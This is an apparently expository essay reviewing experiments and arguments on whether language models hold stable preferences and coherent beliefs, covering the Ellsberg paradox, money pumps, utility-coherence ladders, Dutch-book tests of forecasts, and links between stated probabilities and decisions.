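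Siniscalchi notes that the fee is something of a distraction, because it only determines whether the agent buys the prize on black. The odd thing is that a prize the agent can no longer win affects its choice. Siniscalchi still shares some of the critics' unease, and offers an example that seems to me more damaging. Suppose at most 30 of the balls are yellow. An agent that would have won on black, and had planned to bet on yellow, learns that the ball is not black. It now treats red and yellow as equally likely, with no ambiguity left. Another agent, which would have won nothing on black, learns the same thing but treats the probability of red as anywhere from 1/2 to 1. Ellsberg defined ambiguity by the information a person has, so these two agents, which have the same information, should face the same ambiguity.

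### A variable that remembers

*The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps* proposes a similar but simpler method. The agent uses two sets of probabilities, one with yellow at 4/9 and black at 2/9, and the other with those numbers swapped. It ranks tickets by the lower of their two values. It also stores a correction, which the post calls a "virtual interval". When news changes the gap between the two values of the bets the agent already holds, the correction cancels that change.

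In the swap sequence, the "yellow or black" ticket starts out worth $66.70 under both sets of odds. After the agent learns "not black", that ticket is worth $57.10 under the first set and $40 under the second, while "red or black" is worth $42.90 and $60. An agent without the correction compares the tickets' lowest values, $40 and $42.90, and will pay up to $2.86 to swap back to "red or black". The correction subtracts $8.60 from each ticket's value under the first set of odds and adds $8.60 under the second. The agent's own ticket is then worth $48.60 under both sets, and "red or black" is worth $34.30 at worst, so the agent keeps its ticket.

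So an agent can show the Ellsberg pattern and still avoid the money pump. But its choices then depend on its history in a way that nobody could work out from its current bets and odds. For a language model, the correction would have to be stored in the conversation or in a memory that its operators provide, and a new conversation would erase it.

One commenter on the post objects that immunity to pumps shows only that a method is consistent, and that someone can be consistently wrong. Another adds that paying to remove ambiguity doesn't raise expected winnings, so a Bayesian would do better. I think this is the better criticism. An agent can avoid the pump, but if the unknown odds are as good as they look, paying premiums for known odds will leave it with less money on average. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein in opposing ambiguity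 aversion but doesn't share their demand for consistency. Nehring argues that a rational agent should look for choices that are robust across the possible odds, and that such choices legitimately depend on context.

### A coin between the colours

Raiffa's coin needs no trader and no news. In the three-colour urn, an agent that bets on yellow if the coin lands heads and on black if it lands tails wins with probability

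1/2 × P(yellow) + 1/2 × P(black) = 1/3,

whatever the urn contains. That is exactly the chance of red, so there is no reason to pay even a cent extra for the red ticket.

The coin toss can also determine which of the two Ellsberg choices counts. An agent with the usual preferences then bets on red if the coin lands heads and on "yellow or black" if it lands tails. It wins on heads if the ball is red and on tails if the ball is any other colour, so it has an even chance whatever the colour. The rejected bets, yellow on heads and "red or black" on tails, also give an even chance whatever the colour. The agent therefore strictly prefers its own bet however the coin lands, even though the two packages give the same chance of winning. This situation arises in practice because experimenters often pay subjects for one question picked at random.

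Maxmin is partly consistent with Raiffa's argument, since it ranks a bet on a colour chosen by coin toss above a bet on either colour. But if the coin lands heads, the agent holds a yellow ticket with unknown odds. Considering only that ticket, the agent would pay to exchange it for a red one, or want to toss again. The coin therefore removes the ambiguity only if the agent sticks to the result.

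The stored variable would make the choice persist. The forum post compares this with an example from the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother has one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than choose a child herself, but once the coin has landed she gives the treat to the winner and doesn't toss again. Her behaviour makes sense because the toss gave both children a fair chance. It is harder to see why a bettor should care that a ticket came from a coin toss, when the same ticket bought directly has the same chance of winning.

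None of this convicts the language models that took the known urn every time, because they had no choice of colour to toss for.

### Avoiding odds that can only help

The arguments so far concern agents that follow a rule such as maxmin. Two experiments suggest that many people who avoid ambiguity don't follow such a rule, because they avoid it even when the unknown odds can't be worse than the known ones.

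In *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, subjects win $3 if two draws from the same urn match in colour. Any uneven mixture of colours improves their chances, so a 60/40 urn wins with probability 0.52. The researchers asked subjects twice, to reduce errors, what certain sum they would accept in place of each gamble. On average, subjects valued the known urn 8.5% more highly than the unknown one. The October 2023 version gives the share who preferred the known urn as 55% in the abstract but 45% in the introduction, while the November 2022 draft gives 55% in both.

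Subjects avoided the unknown urn in the main gamble even though they seemed to realise that a lopsided urn was good for them. When the researchers had some of them compare two urns with unknown contents, one of which was sure to be more lopsided, they correctly preferred that one. Another version of the abstract of *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* attributes much of the effect to a dislike of complexity, which explains about 43% of the variation in this gamble and 38% in Ellsberg's original.

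Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, used a design closer to Ellsberg's. One urn held 49 white and 51 red balls, and the second held 100 green and yellow balls in an unknown ratio. Subjects could bet $10 on white, green or yellow. Before betting, they would see two balls drawn from the second urn, with the first put back before the second draw. They had to say in advance how they would bet after each possible result: green twice, yellow twice, green then yellow, or yellow then green.

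Many subjects chose to bet on white after both mixed results. But there is a better plan: bet on green after "green then yellow", and on yellow after "yellow then green". If the share of green balls is g, each of these results has probability g(1 − g), so they are equally likely whatever the urn contains. Given a mixed result, the plan wins with probability

1/2 × g + 1/2 × (1 − g) = 1/2,

and white wins with probability 0.49. The order of the two balls works as Raiffa's coin, already tossed for the subject. Betting on white after any two of the four results is worse than some other plan for every mixture of green and yellow.

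Of 27 subjects, 18 chose an inferior plan of this kind. The sample is small, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 83%. Still, two-thirds is similar to the rate of ambiguity aversion in ordinary Ellsberg experiments, and the behaviour seems to be the same. Of the 17 who bet on white after both mixed results, 15 said they would also have bet on white without seeing any draws. The subjects can't defend their choices by citing a lack of commitment either, because they fixed the whole plan in advance.

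Maxmin, α-maxmin and the smooth model allow the Ellsberg pattern but not these plans, because all three forbid choosing a bet that is worse under every possible set of odds. If language models learned their caution from human writing, they may have learned this cruder habit rather than one of the tidier rules that theorists wrote to explain it. A language model that always takes whichever bet has stated odds would make the same mistake.

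The experimental evidence on Al-Najjar and Weinstein's question about regret is mixed. *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* reports that Kuzmics and colleagues found in earlier work that subjects made fewer of these choices after watching explanatory videos, as one would expect if the choices were errors. But the subjects who had just shown they understood lopsided urns kept avoiding the unknown urn.

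## The view that models have no stable preferences to test

The fourth view does not assume, as the other three do, that something stable lies behind a model's choices. A model's answer may imitate what people tend to write after such a question, suit a role that the prompt suggests, or be due to chance. If so, calling the model incoherent is no more accurate than saying it follows a consistent policy, because its answers don't come from a single set of preferences.

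### Preferences that grow coherent with scale

The best-known evidence against this view comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between outcomes such as receiving a sum of money or seeing a law passed. The set contained 510 outcomes in 30 categories. They then tried to reproduce the choices with a utility function that assigned one number to each outcome. The function fit the choices well, even though they had sampled each choice independently, and the fit was better for larger models. They took this as a sign that large models develop value systems and do more than parrot opinions.

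Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reply that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy. They think a real preference should also extend to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should still prefer A after someone improves A.

To test this, the researchers built "ladders" of seven statements. The middle statement comes from Mazeika's collection. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of it, changing a single property, such as the quality of a generator. A second model, GPT-5.5, checked the ladders, and 100 of 146 passed. The researchers compared every statement on every ladder with the same 30 comparison statements, 20 times each, swapping the order of the options in half the trials. Each pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement gives a curve of seven win rates, for a total of 3,000 curves per model. The main score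 is the share of curves that never fall as the statement improves.

The average over sixteen model configurations was 59.5%. Six models ran with reasoning both off and on:

| Model | Curves that never fall, reasoning off | Reasoning on | Curves with a significant upward trend, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
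| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning raised the score of all three GPT-5.4 models, and Nano with reasoning beat the much larger standard model without it. Outside that family the gains were small, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid got worse. Larger models didn't reliably score higher. Mini beat the standard model both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 60.0%, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues note that companies often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

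### How often a stable chooser would fail

The test is harsh, so a score of 60% is better than it sounds. Suppose a model's true chances of picking the seven statements are 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90%, which is the researchers' own example of a curve that passes. If the 20 trials were independent, the observed win rates would dip at least once about 60% of the time, and the model would fail despite having a perfectly orderly preference.

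In practice the trials were far from independent. The researchers set the temperature to 0, and most win rates were near 0 or 1, so sampling noise explains less than this example suggests. But a clumsy phrase in one statement could still lead the model to misjudge it in all 20 trials. A model with a fixed cut-off on each ladder that misjudged one statement in twenty this way would pass between 74% and 78% of the time, depending on where the cut-off falls. Five of the sixteen configurations scored 74% or more, so a stable preference with a modest error rate could account for the best results. To account for the score of GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning, the error rate would have to be about one statement in four, which is hard to attribute to occasional mistakes.

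Many failures are also milder than the word "incoherent" suggests. The researchers describe the fault as a preference cycle, in which the model prefers A to B and an improved A to A, yet prefers B to the improved A. But a model also fails the test when the win rate falls from 90% to 85%. It still usually prefers the ladder statement in that case, so there is no cycle unless the win rate falls below 50%.

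The score can also be too high, because a model that rejects all seven statements in favour of the comparison has a flat curve, which passes. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest score, but its average curve barely rises, even though the model puts the statements in the intended order 98% of the time when it compares them with each other. In all six models in the table, reasoning reduced the share of curves with a significant upward trend. Some of the gain from reasoning may therefore come from curves that stay at the top or bottom and so have no reversals.

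Ajayi and colleagues also use less strict measures to check whether the models' choices follow the ladders, and the results are much better. Across all configurations, 77.2% of curves had a significant upward trend. The closest curve without reversals explained 93% of the variation in win rates on average. A simple statistical model also predicted choices outside its training data from a statement's position on its ladder and the comparison statement. Given one choice for the ladder statement and one against it, it ranked them correctly 92% of the time, compared with 66% when the researchers shuffled the positions.

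The measures can give very different results. For GLM-4.5 Base, which has had no training as an assistant, only 10.1% of curves never fall, but 87.4% have a significant upward trend. Its preferences mostly run in the expected direction, but the curves have many small dips.

The researchers argue that the failures can't be simple noise, because noise would affect all topics equally. With reasoning on, the average score was 89% for statements about life and species but 39% for personal freedom. They suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training data. This is plausible, but the first topic has only four ladders and the second only three, and religion, which also scored low, has one. Noise also wouldn't affect all topics equally, since a chooser makes more mistakes when two options are close in value.

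### Two ways of asking for a price

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, August 2026) deals with noise more directly, by averaging repeated answers. It audits a common use of language models, in which a program reads a description of what a person wants and estimates how much that person would pay for something.

The model estimates how much a person values items by answering two kinds of question. One asks for the most the person would pay for a single item. The other gives prices for two items and asks how far the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. Suppose the model says that a traveller would pay up to $400 for one flight and $450 for another. If both cost $360, it should also say that the second price would have to rise by $50 to make the traveller indifferent.

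In the audit, researchers asked each of six models 300 such questions about flights, apartments and hotels, repeating each question 15 times. They then assigned the items the dollar values that made the answers most consistent, and tested whether the remaining inconsistency was larger than chance would produce. They ran this test separately for nine combinations of setting and personal description. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B failed all nine, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed four.

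The typical remaining error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. Qwen had the largest error on hotels, so it probably had fewer failures because its answers varied more, not because they were more consistent. In direct comparisons of the two kinds of question, the answers differed by more than chance would explain in 42% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. Each model clearly favoured opposite items under the two kinds of question in one to six of its 48 comparisons.

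Random error would average out over repeated calls, so these mismatches aren't noise. The answers are stable but depend on the form of the question, and no single set of values explains the answers to both forms. However, the audit has no human comparison, and people's stated prices also depend on how the question is asked. The audit also concerns a stranger's preferences, and a model could have firm preferences of its own but still be poor at putting a price on someone else's.

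### Must a next-word predictor have cycles?

Experiments can only show that particular models are inconsistent. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that inconsistency is built into LLMs, because picking answers by how likely they are to come next can't work like picking actions by their value.

Suppose a model is unsure which ranking of three actions fits the text best. It gives a 40% probability to the ranking A, B, C, and 20% each to B, C, A; C, A, B; and C, B, A. If someone asks it to choose between A and B, it answers A, because the rankings that put A above B add up to 60%. It also chooses B over C and C over A, each with 60%. None of the rankings contains a cycle, but the model's answers form one, so a trader could charge it a small fee for each swap. Sampling each answer at random makes the problem worse, because even two different rankings can then produce a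 cycle.

The same thing can happen with beliefs. In another of Goldstein's examples, a model assigns probabilities of 30% to A, 40% to B, and 30% to "A or B", although A and B can't both be true. At those odds it would pay $70 for two $100 tickets, one on A and one on B, and sell a $100 ticket on "A or B" for $30, losing $40 whatever happens.

Goldstein concludes that these failures are unlike human biases. Psychologists explain a human mistake as something that interferes with a person's underlying beliefs and desires. On this account, a language model has no underlying beliefs or desires to interfere with, because it only follows its token probabilities.

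Goldstein states two assumptions behind the argument. The first is that the model's answers to different questions all derive from one set of probabilities over rankings. The second is that these probabilities are well spread out. If one ranking has more than half of the total probability, a model that always gives its most likely answer will always follow that ranking and never produce a cycle. Goldstein defends the second assumption by pointing out that training on text rewards a model for spreading its predictions over many continuations. That is true of the first stage of training, but developers then train chat models to give preferred answers, which can concentrate the probabilities. The win rates near 0 and 1 in the ladder study suggest that this often happens.

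The argument is weakened further if a model reasons before it answers. Once the model has written out the expected value of each option, only one next word may be plausible. Nothing in next-word prediction prevents the most likely answer from also being the most valuable one. Goldstein grants that such a model is conceivable but thinks training works against it. The "never" in the title is therefore stronger than the argument supports.

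Older evidence also suggests that cycles are less common than the argument implies. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, collected 60,000 choices between simple gambles from ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. They applied two standards that allow for random variation. The first requires the majority choices to be free of cycles, and the second requires the choices to look like random draws from a mixture of cycle-free rankings. Goldstein's example meets only the second.

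The researchers tested each standard 300 times and found substantial evidence against the first only once and against the second ten times. But their gambles changed in even steps, each offering a slightly better chance of a slightly smaller prize than the last, so a model could rank them easily. Cyclic preferences may be more common among outcomes that are harder to compare.

### Remembering the urn

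Ellsberg's urn has a problem that these tests mostly avoid. Textbooks, lecture notes and web pages have described it for decades, usually with the typical answer. A model trained on those descriptions may choose the known odds because it is repeating that answer.

Recall of training texts would explain the uniform urn answers that Bini and colleagues found, but not GPT-4's failure to show the equally famous Allais pattern. The strong avoidance of the unknown urn also persisted when Tak and colleagues changed the prize and wording, but a model can recognise a lightly disguised problem, so this result doesn't rule out recall. Many of the texts also explain why the usual choices violate Savage's axioms, so recall could lead a model either to make those choices or to avoid them.

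A response learned from books can still be a preference, just as people pick up much of their caution from stories and advice. The test is how widely the model applies it. A model that avoids unknown odds only when it reads about urns and coloured balls has memorised an answer. If it also prefers a supplier with a known failure rate to an equally promising one with no record, it has something closer to a policy.

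### One role or many

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds proposed in 2023 that a chatbot has no single character and plays whichever one fits the conversation. An actor can play a miser one day and a spendthrift the next without being inconsistent. On this view, a researcher who combines answers from separate conversations may be comparing two characters and mistaking the difference between them for inconsistency in the model.

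Goldstein accepts part of this. Within one conversation, a model can read its earlier answers and make the next one fit. If it has said that two mutually exclusive events, A and B, are 30% and 40% likely, it can work out that "A or B" is 70% likely. An agent that exists only for the length of a conversation could therefore be coherent even if the underlying model isn't. But this kind of coherence may be arbitrary, because the first answer can depend on chance and later answers only have to agree with it. The model could be coherent within each of two conversations and still recommend opposite bets in them.

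How coherent a model needs to be depends on how it is used. Someone who wants advice once deals with a single role, but a firm that runs thousands of conversations a day is affected by their combined result, and a trader looking for a cycle in the model's preferences can open as many conversations as needed to find one. Roles also explain conflicting answers better when the prompts differ. If identical prompts with no hint of a character get conflicting answers, a defender of the role view has to say that the model takes on a new character each time. The mixture standard of Song and colleagues describes exactly this behaviour, and it was generally the best description of nine of their ten Llama models. However, a model with a single fixed ranking would also meet that standard, so the result doesn't show that the models were changing roles.

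Changing roles is a poor explanation for the Ellsberg pattern. Bini and colleagues put both urn questions in one prompt, so the models made the conflicting choices within a single role.

### Stable preferences behind imperfect choices

Inconsistent choices don't rule out stable preferences, because an agent can have stable preferences and still make errors when choosing. A researcher can allow for these errors by estimating them together with the preferences.

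Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, fitted a simple model of this kind to language models' choices between drugs, policies and software packages. Each option had four ratings, such as a drug's efficacy and safety, and neither option was better on all four. A formula with one weight per rating, plus an allowance for chance, predicted 80.4% of the choices on new problems, so the choices followed fairly steady priorities. But in the language models' own reports, the rating given as most important had the most influence in the formula only 61% of the time.

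In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts had Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B play three games in which a player's own gain can conflict with a partner's gain or with the environment. One part of their statistical model describes the value the player places on its own payoff, the partner's payoff, equality and the environment. The other part describes how the player falls short of choosing the best action. The player may look only one round ahead, care less about later rounds, repeat its last move, or answer at random.

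The player also chooses better actions more often without always choosing the best one. The probability of an action is proportional to

exp(β × value of the action),

where β measures how precisely the player follows its own values. With two actions, if β times the difference in value is 2, the player picks the better one 88% of the time. If it also answers at random one time in ten, the figure falls to 84%. Its preference is the same throughout, although a strict consistency test would record many violations.

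The researchers used prompts to assign each model 24 different sets of priorities, and also ran the games with none assigned. Estimating a model's preferences and errors together predicted unseen choices better than assuming that the model pursued its assigned priorities perfectly. Parameters estimated from one game also usually predicted choices in another, without refitting, at least as accurately as that assumption did.

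This is the best evidence in the group for stable preferences behind imperfect choices, but most of it comes from models that were told what to value. It shows that a model can keep to a role across different games, which is compatible with the role view. But models prompted to care only about the environment gave it an average weight of 0.99 out of a maximum of 1 in one game, and 0.42 in another.

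When assigned no priorities, all three models put almost no weight on the partner's payoff in any of the games. But when Abels and colleagues gave them fifteen sets of one-off choices (ten established tests and five designed for the study), they valued the partner's payoff about as much as their own. The gap remained in the final round of each game, so poor planning doesn't explain it. Like the price audit, this suggests that models' preferences are fairly stable within one kind of task but change between kinds. The urn questions are more like the one-off choices than the games, so a model that avoids unknown odds in a one-off question may not avoid them when it acts over several rounds.

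The researchers tried only one wording for each game and each set of priorities, and they caution that their method doesn't uniquely separate preferences from errors. The same difficulty would arise with the urns. Suppose a model takes the known urn 70% of the time. It may have a slight preference for known odds that it follows imprecisely, or it may always prefer them but answer at random 60% of the time. Both accounts predict 70%, so repeating the question can't show which is right.

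## Whether models' stated probabilities can explain their choices

If a model is a Bayesian with unstated beliefs, an experimenter can ask it to state them. The stated probabilities should be consistent with one another and should explain the model's choices. Researchers have tested language models for both, but with stock returns, world events and medical diagnoses rather than Ellsberg's urns.

### De Finetti's theorem

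The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed in 1937 that the probabilities someone states for a finite set of events fit some probability distribution if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. A tester can check for a Dutch book by treating each stated probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, then looking for a set of bets that makes money in every possible outcome. The tester needs to know how the events are logically related, but not which of them happened.

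Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the size of the guaranteed profit to measure incoherence:

arbitrage profit = the highest worst-case profit a bettor can secure by staking at most 1 unit in total.

The bettor may bet for or against any event. Without the cap on stakes, the bettor could make any Dutch book as profitable as they liked by raising the stakes.

In one of their examples, a model forecast a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1. These two events can't both happen, so a return between −1 and 1 should have a probability of 0.7833, but the model gave it 0.8167. At prices set by these probabilities, a bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each of the two narrow ranges for a total of 0.2611, and sell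 a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. Whatever the stock does, the bettor collects as much on the first two tickets as they owe on the third, so they keep the difference in price, about 0.011.

The arbitrage profit also equals the smallest adjustment that makes the stated probabilities consistent, measured by the largest change to any one of them. Raising the two narrow probabilities by 0.011 each and lowering the wide one by 0.011 makes the three agree, and they would still disagree if each changed by less than that. So a profit of 0.2 means that at least one stated probability has to change by 20 percentage points or more.

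A forecast with a profit of zero can still be bad. For example, someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is perfectly coherent but almost certainly wrong.

### Forecasts of stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar used 100 stock-days in their main test, each one stock on one date in the second half of 2025. The prompt gave the stock's previous 60 daily returns but not the company's name. They divided the next day's return into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, and asked about each event in a separate conversation, as unconnected users would. Across all the variations, they collected 365,100 answers from 15 models.

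The most coherent model was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, with an average profit of 0.0021 per unit staked. The profit reached 0.01 on only six of the 100 stock-days, so the example above is unusually bad. Still, rounding could explain a profit of at most 0.00005. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, had an average profit of 0.199, about a hundred times as much. The models differed far less in accuracy, with average squared errors from 0.197 to 0.216, though the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

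Chance explains little of the inconsistency among GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts. The model gave the same answer on all five passes to 95% of the questions, and averaging its answers reduced the inconsistency only modestly.

They were also easy to disturb. In one set of variations, Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person requesting the forecast, and some notes raised the average profit about tenfold. The largest increases came from a remark that the person felt optimistic and from a self-described amateur's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Mentioning having had coffee, or a phone battery at 70%, also produced a significant increase.

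A note about optimism could reasonably change a forecast, but it shouldn't make the forecast incoherent. A model could raise the probability that the stock gains and lower the probability that it loses by the same amount. Instead, the note probably pulled many of the answers in the same direction regardless of the event. If a model moves its probabilities for both an event and its opposite towards 70%, the two will add up to more than 100%.

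Asking about all 14 events in one prompt nearly eliminated the incoherence, so the model can evidently produce probabilities that add up when it sees the related questions together. Adding information or instructions to the prompt was less reliable. Giving the model a count of how often past returns fell in each range made its forecasts more coherent, but telling it to do the count itself, or giving it a news headline about the company, made them less coherent.

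### One event, two descriptions

A Bayesian attaches probabilities to events, so describing an event differently shouldn't change its probability. This property is called extensionality. Filbry, Melo and Gal tested it in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) with ten pairs of questions about future events. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 3% probability that direct conflict between India and Pakistan would cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027, but 10% that the death toll would "reach four figures". Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B gave 20% for the first wording and 10% for the second.

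This failure is more basic than an arithmetic error. A Dutch book is a set of bets on events that together guarantee a loss, so testing a model for one requires a single probability for each event. If the model's probabilities depend on how an event is described, the event has no single probability to check against the others.

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models' stated probabilities follow two basic rules. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88% chance that it would not. A narrower event should not be more likely than a broader one that includes it, but Gemini gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%.

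When each question had its own conversation, almost every combination of model and rule produced violations in more than half the scenarios. When the questions came one after another in the same conversation, violations fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

The rates are high partly because a gap of one percentage point counts the same as a gap of fifty. The researchers also sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.7, so a model might have given different numbers to the same wording asked twice. And some of the paired questions aren't quite equivalent. In one pair, one question asks whether federal courts will "block" certain restrictions on postal ballots and the other asks whether they will "strike down" the restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, but striking it down also blocks it, so striking down can't be more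 likely than blocking. Gemini gave striking down 35% and blocking 30%, and Gemma gave them 70% and 60%, so both were incoherent even allowing for the difference in meaning.

Filbry and colleagues then asked models to identify invented proteins, giving them a prior and all the figures needed to update it. In one case, Gemma without reasoning put 64% on the most likely protein and 36% on another, whereas Bayes' rule gives 97% and 3%. With reasoning on, it got the exact answer. Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, found that among models not yet trained for chat, the larger and more capable ones updated more consistently with Bayes' rule.

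The protein task shows that a modern reasoning model can do Bayesian calculations, which makes the Bayesian view more plausible than it was for older models. But the prompt supplied the prior, so the task doesn't show that a model uses probabilities of its own when it bets.

### Do the stated numbers guide the decisions?

A model could state coherent probabilities but not use them when it acts. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in medical diagnosis. They described a patient and asked the model for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they gave the same description and asked the model to diagnose the disease, rule it out, or decline to decide.

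They derived two conditions that the stated probabilities must meet to be the beliefs behind the decisions.

First, the decision shouldn't reveal anything about the patient that the stated probability leaves out. Suppose a model states 30% for 100 patients, then diagnoses the disease in half of them and rules it out in the other half. If 40% of the first half turn out to have the disease and 20% of the second half do, the model's decisions drew on information that its stated 30% didn't contain. An agent that really believed 30% in every case might vary its decisions at random, but it couldn't have sorted the patients this well.

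The second condition is that decisions must move in one direction as the stated probability rises. With two possible actions, a model fails this condition if it diagnoses the disease more often at 60% than at 40%, but less often at 80% than at 60%.

Yamin and colleagues proved that these conditions are jointly necessary and sufficient. If both hold, some near-rational agent with the stated probabilities as its true beliefs would behave exactly as the model does. If either fails, no such agent exists, whatever it might want. Near-rational here means that the agent picks its chances q of taking each action to maximise

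(the average expected utility of the actions, weighted by q) − C(q),

where C is a cost that allows for some randomness or for a pull towards a default action. The class is wider than SEU, and it includes some agents that are cautious about what their own utilities are. Passing the test therefore wouldn't show that a model maximises expected utility, while failing it rules out much more than SEU.

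The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition, mostly by small amounts. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the disease by an average of 15% for Llama, but by only 5% or 6% for the other three, and for two of those the margin of error included zero. Nine combinations clearly met the second condition, six met its weaker form, and only Llama on the fever cases violated it.

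A model can fail the first condition even if it has a single belief about a patient, because it may report that belief imprecisely. The decision then provides a second, independent reading of the belief, and two imprecise readings predict better than one. Failure therefore shows only that the stated number is not exactly the belief behind the decision, not that the model has no such belief.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' stated probabilities were consistent with each other. If a model estimates that half of a group of patients are over 50, and gives a 30% risk to those over 50 and 10% to the rest, it should give 20% for the whole group. The models' errors on this test were typically much larger than those of a simple statistical model trained on the data. Models whose decisions matched their stated probabilities well weren't reliably better at it, so a model can apparently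 act on probabilities that are inconsistent with each other.

### One belief behind many answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, allow from the start for models reporting their beliefs imprecisely. They took 500 cases in each of three settings: screening for kidney disease, predicting the results of social-science experiments, and the party game Werewolf, in which players try to identify the secret werewolf among them. They asked a model 16 questions about each case, three about how likely something was and thirteen about what to do. They assumed that all the model's answers about a case depended on a single hidden number, its degree of belief. They inferred this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

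The most capable models' answers predicted their decisions well. The predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined. It was less predictive for weak models, whose decisions were also harder to predict.

Some decisions came in matched sets. A model might have to act if the probability was above one third, take a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1, or treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. For an agent that cares only about the average result, all three imply the same cut-off. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to using that cut-off each time, but weaker models often bet only at a higher probability. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief, though not necessarily in the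 form of probabilities.

This is the best evidence that a model's stated probabilities and its choices have a common source. It doesn't apply directly to the urns, because no single probability of drawing yellow can predict both choices in the Ellsberg pattern.

Beliefs may also take shape during a conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability many times after each passage. Differences between passages accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. If beliefs do form this way, a bettor who collects prices from separate conversations may be trading against several sets of beliefs, each of which could be coherent. This would fit the sharp drop in violations when Filbry and colleagues kept their questions in one conversation, although a model that can see its earlier answers may also just be matching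 new answers to them.

### What incoherent statements leave open

The stock and world-event forecasts count against a simple version of the Bayesian view, in which a model has one set of probabilities and reports it when asked, but they don't refute the Bayesian view itself. Andrews and Sarkar note that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not correspond to its true beliefs. Beliefs also don't have to be perfectly coherent to help explain behaviour. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) points out that people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent, but are coherent enough for the concept of belief to apply.

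Incoherence may also do little harm to a decision. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) treats incoherence as a warning sign rather than proof of a problem. The paper studied statistical models whose current predictions disagree with the ones they expect to make after seeing more data. This disagreement often changed which data the models chose to collect, but the harm depended mainly on how accurate their predictions were.

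But separating beliefs from statements has a price for the Bayesian view, because a defender then needs tests that work from choices alone.

Coherent probabilities wouldn't show that a model's stated beliefs explain its choices either. Suppose a model says that red and black each have a 50% chance in Ellsberg's unknown urn, then chooses the known urn when betting on either colour. Its probabilities add up, but they give it no reason to prefer either urn, so they can explain its choices only if it was breaking ties. A distrustful Bayesian would give different probabilities, such as 45% for red when red pays and 45% for black when black pays. If the tester treated both answers as referring to the same urn, De Finetti's test would show a profit of 0.05 per unit staked. The agent's beliefs would still be coherent, because it thinks the urn's contents depend on the bet.

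### Probabilities stated as a range

All of these tests require a single number for each event, which an agent following a worst-case rule doesn't have. In the three-colour urn, it considers any chance of yellow from 0 to 2/3 possible, and any chance of "red or black" from 1/3 to 1. If it had to give one number for each and gave the worst case, it would say 0 and 1/3. Exactly one of the two events must happen, so a bettor could buy half a ticket on each for a total of 1/6 and collect 1/2. Although the agent is following its rule perfectly, this profit of 1/3 per unit staked is higher than the average for any of the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested.

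Ranges need a different standard, which is that the lowest probability of an event and the highest probability of its opposite should add up to 1. The ranges here meet it, since 0 + 1 = 1 and 2/3 + 1/3 = 1. If a model stated ranges that met this standard and chose according to their lower ends, it would fit the rule-based view better than a model that stated single numbers, whether or not those numbers were coherent.

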